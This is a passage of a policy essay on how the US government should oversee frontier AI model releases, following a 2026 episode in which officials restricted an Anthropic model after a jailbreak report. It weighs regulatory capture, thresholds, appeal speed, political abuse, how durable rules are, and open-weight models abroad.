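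Their description is largely right. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had good reason not to after just watching the government shut down its rival's best product. The description fits less well for a developer releasing a less capable model, since nobody has shown that such a company needs permission. Without the text of the framework, no developer can be sure whether its next model will need it.

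The episode is weaker evidence against oversight in general, because it mostly shows what happens when a government acts without a law designed for the purpose. Anthropic lost its newest products for almost three weeks but still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Conner thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, officials were right to act within days, and a six-month procedure would have been useless.

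A better law would have to let the government act quickly and correct its mistakes quickly. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, recommended that Congress create a body to evaluate models and, separately, a narrow emergency power to act on its findings. Officials using that power would have to put their reasons in writing, respect strict time limits and face review by a judge. If these rules had applied in June, Anthropic would have known what to fix and when the ban would end. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* also found something useful in the June order, a government test of when a model becomes dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

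### Rules that help the largest companies

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November proposals obvious "regulatory capture." Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are supposed to govern. VandeHei and Allen reported that Sacks thinks large labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, especially when they sell a single family of models. He said the rules wouldn't work at all for the many small custom models businesses use.

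Oversight that costs every developer the same amount takes a larger share of revenue from small companies. If audits and evaluators cost each developer $20 million a year, a company that earns $20 billion would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on them, while one that earns $50 million would spend 40 percent. Requiring a separate evaluation for each model would cost companies with many models more. At $1 million per evaluation, a lab with one model would pay $1 million, while a software firm that had adapted 300 models for its customers would pay $300 million.

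Lawmakers can avoid most of this by exempting small companies, as California and New York do with their $500 million revenue threshold. They could also let one evaluation of the original model cover adapted versions, unless an adaptation removes safeguards or adds a dangerous capability. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against a rule that treats every model alike, but much weaker against the laws states have passed.

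Size thresholds have problems too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter. A firm just below the threshold also has a reason to stay there. If it earns $495 million, another $10 million in sales would add $20 million in new costs, so it might turn customers away. Phasing in the duties would reduce this incentive.

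Thresholds based on computing power become outdated as training methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A small company could then build it without crossing the threshold in Anthropic's proposal. The NSA's test avoids this problem by measuring what a model can do, regardless of its developer's size. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules cover it, so small developers would need a cheap screening test.

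A rule that helps large companies isn't necessarily bad. A law that makes every dairy pasteurize its milk helps the people who drink it, and it also helps dairies that already pasteurize, because competitors can no longer undercut them by skipping the expense.

Suppose a licensing rule raises the profits of established AI companies by $1 billion, costs their customers $3 billion in higher prices, and prevents $10 billion in expected harm. Society gains $8 billion overall. If the rule prevented only $1 billion in harm, society would lose $1 billion. The companies gain $1 billion either way, so we can't tell from their gain whether the rule benefits society.

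When an AI company proposes a rule, the details are still worth reading closely. A requirement to test models for their ability to attack hospitals protects the public no matter who proposed it, but requiring developers to have five years' experience training frontier models would mostly protect the companies that already have it.

Companies could also try to use a regulator against one another. The June ban followed a report from Amazon. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, objected that the government had disabled a model within 24 hours of "a corporate complaint." Amazon invests heavily in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate, but the next report could come from a direct competitor. A regulator can reduce this danger by having independent testers reproduce the problem before it imposes anything longer than a brief emergency pause.

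### What regulators know, and when they know it

Officials usually know less about a model than the people who built it. This was true in June even though the US and British governments had both helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Either those tests missed a serious weakness, or officials overreacted when they heard about a minor one. Anthropic had warned that nobody can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so finding a jailbreak doesn't show how dangerous the model is.

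A badly designed order can also make a problem harder to fix. Rozenshtein pointed out that cutting off foreign employees might prevent some of the researchers who could fix the problem from working on it.

When dangerous models are rare, even a fairly good test can block more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose developers submit 200 models, 10 of which are dangerous, and a regulator's test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones. The test would block 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked models would be safe.

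Whether blocking 19 safe models to stop 9 dangerous ones is acceptable depends on how quickly the regulator corrects its mistakes. In our main example, releasing the dangerous model cost society a net $12 billion, so blocking 9 such models saves $108 billion. If each safe model is worth $8 billion and the regulator blocks it forever, the 19 mistakes cost $152 billion, and the public would be better off without the regulator. If an appeal or a second test releases each safe model after a delay that costs $500 million, the mistakes cost only $9.5 billion, so a fast appeal protects the public as well as the companies.

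Government also knows some things that companies don't. An intelligence agency may know which criminals or foreign armies are trying to use AI and which systems they plan to attack. A government tester can also compare several rivals' models, while each company knows only its own. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's testing center examine their models before release since 2024. The institute sees this as a reason to keep testing voluntary, but it also suggests that a mandatory system could build on existing arrangements.

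Even lawmakers who understand the technology can act too late. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis, in July 2010, after US unemployment had peaked at 10 percent. The June order came nearly two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and its 60-day deadline fell on August 1. By then, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general sale, so officials had to improvise with the two models that most needed a procedure.

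Laws can also come too early, which is why Amodei at first preferred disclosure to detailed rules. A law about hacking and biological weapons might not cover a danger nobody has thought of yet. But waiting until the danger is certain isn't a good answer for models that could do irreversible harm, because certainty might come only after the harm is done.

Congress could write the lasting parts into law, such as who decides, on what evidence, and how decisions can be appealed, and let an agency update the tests. That gives the agency more discretion, which worries people who remember what happened in June. Congress also can't leave everything to the agency, because under the major questions doctrine, US courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. War on the Rocks concluded that such permission may be the only durable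 legal basis for AI oversight.

### A government with its own interests

Officials have no commercial reason to release a dangerous model, but they can have other reasons to treat companies unfairly. When the Commerce Department sent its June letter, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over its refusal to allow some military uses of its models. The Pentagon had named the company a "supply chain risk" three days after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. According to Lawfare, that left little room for the consultation and written findings that the law requires. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls.

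This doesn't prove that the June action was revenge, because the jailbreak report gave officials a separate reason to act. But they reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and they published no evidence that could rule out revenge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it was hard to tell whether safety or dislike of Anthropic had motivated the decision. A government that wants people to trust its safety decisions has to make its motives clearer.

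Conner describes how an administration could abuse a secret power to choose who gets early access. It could count the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold up one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but outsiders might not find out under an unpublished framework.

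The government may also want a dangerous capability for itself. A model that finds unknown software flaws can help an intelligence agency break into foreign networks, and the agency loses that advantage when someone repairs the flaws. The NSA both defends American systems and spies on foreign ones. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the government may get them up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. If the agency used that time to find 100 flaws in software that hospitals rely on, it would have a reason to report some and keep others secret.

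The order includes some protection against this. It created a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws, and it lets the framework limit how the government may use a model. The public can't judge how strict those limits are until it can read them. One sensible rule would assign evaluation to an agency with no spying duties and let the NSA advise it.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns of a wider danger in restricting access. If only a few companies and agencies can use the best models, they gain economic and political power over everyone else. Outside researchers also find it harder to check the models. The paper recommends focusing on resilience, which means making society harder to attack, for instance by repairing software faster. It notes that the Trump administration instead proposed cutting $700 million from the budget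 of the federal agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity.

Resilience is valuable whatever else governments do, because someone will eventually build and publish another model like Mythos. But it works better against some dangers than others. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but vaccinating millions of people against a new virus takes far longer. Repairs also take time to develop, and restricting a model provides some of that time. The Stimson Center itself accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and its warning applies most strongly to permanent restrictions.

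If the government stayed out, the executives of a few companies would still decide who may use the most capable models, and voters can't remove them. Conner proposes giving the executive branch only a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule it. These safeguards wouldn't stop every abuse, but they would make abuses harder to hide and quicker to undo.

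### When officials change

A new president can reverse a government's approach to AI as thoroughly as a new chief executive can reverse a company's. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Policy can also change under the same president. In early June, Trump's administration opposed any license for new models, but before the month ended it was approving GPT-5.6's customers one by one.

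How long a rule lasts depends largely on how many people must agree to change it.

| Kind of rule | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 |
| Private letter from an agency | The agency | Commerce lifted its restrictions on Anthropic after 18 days |
| Executive order | The president alone | Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day |
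| Agency regulation | The agency, usually after public notice and comment | Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind a Biden-era rule on exports of chips and model weights |
| Federal statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house without the president | The law behind the June letter dates from 2018 and has outlasted two changes of president |

Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a party with a narrow majority can rarely repeal a statute alone. Suppose each new president has a 50 percent chance of wanting to end AI oversight, and Congress would agree one time in five. An executive order then has a 12.5 percent chance of surviving three changes of president, and a statute about a 73 percent chance.

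A law can stay in force while officials change how they use it. Congress wrote the 2018 export law mainly with foreign buyers of sensitive technology in mind, but eight years later officials used it to shut off a chatbot in Ohio. A president can also weaken a law without repealing it by appointing officials who won't enforce it or by cutting their budget. A duty that courts can enforce, such as "the agency must publish its findings within 30 days," is harder to neglect than a power that officials "may" use.

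The James Madison Institute warns that a regulatory choke point created with good intentions "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. "Inevitably" is too strong, since the Federal Aviation Administration has approved aircraft designs under presidents of both parties for decades. But supporters of a draft law should still ask whether they would accept the same powers in the hands of a president they distrust.

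A law that blocks useful models or protects large companies would be as hard to repeal as a good one. Congress can limit that risk by making some provisions expire after, say, five years unless it renews them. But a careful law could then lapse because Congress was busy or divided.

### Models beyond a government's reach

American rules don't bind a developer in Beijing that has no business in the United States. The August framework isn't meant to bind such developers, and it excludes all open-weight models. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

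Open weights are difficult to control even domestically. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate them. Export rules generally exempt software that is already widely distributed, so controls on weights probably have to apply before publication.

Strict national rules could make things worse if they push customers toward less careful suppliers. A German hospital that lost access to Fable overnight in June had good reason to look for a model Washington couldn't switch off. The Stimson Center expects that some countries would turn to Chinese models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the United States can't stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls.

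But a national rule can be useful even if it only delays the spread of a capability. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that open models are 6 to 9 months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction could give defenders about that long to prepare, as Project Glasswing was meant to do. Restricting access to a model also makes it harder for foreign developers to train their own models on its answers, which might lengthen the gap.

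National rules also reach the developers with a clear lead today. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all run by American companies, so one US law could stop them from racing one another and cover their internal use of models. Countries with large markets can also regulate foreign developers. The EU's AI Act applies to those that offer their models in Europe, so a company in China or California must comply or give up its European customers.

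Governments can also act at other points. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are one candidate because developers can't download them. A government could also ban cloud companies from running a particular dangerous model. That wouldn't stop someone with their own computers, but it would make large attacks more expensive.

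How long a country can slow down alone depends on its lead. Suppose American companies are nine months (about 270 days) ahead of foreign ones, and a US law makes American companies wait 75 days before using each new model to build the next. If each wait delayed American progress by the full 75 days and foreign companies didn't slow down, the lead would disappear during the fourth wait. The lead would probably last longer, because American companies could do other useful work while they waited, and foreign companies that copy them would have less to copy.

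The United States could use that time to negotiate. On November 30, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. A pact would need a way to check that each country was keeping to it, just as rival companies need to see each other's progress. Foreign governments would also want to know what rules American companies already follow, which the United States can't show them while it keeps its framework secret.
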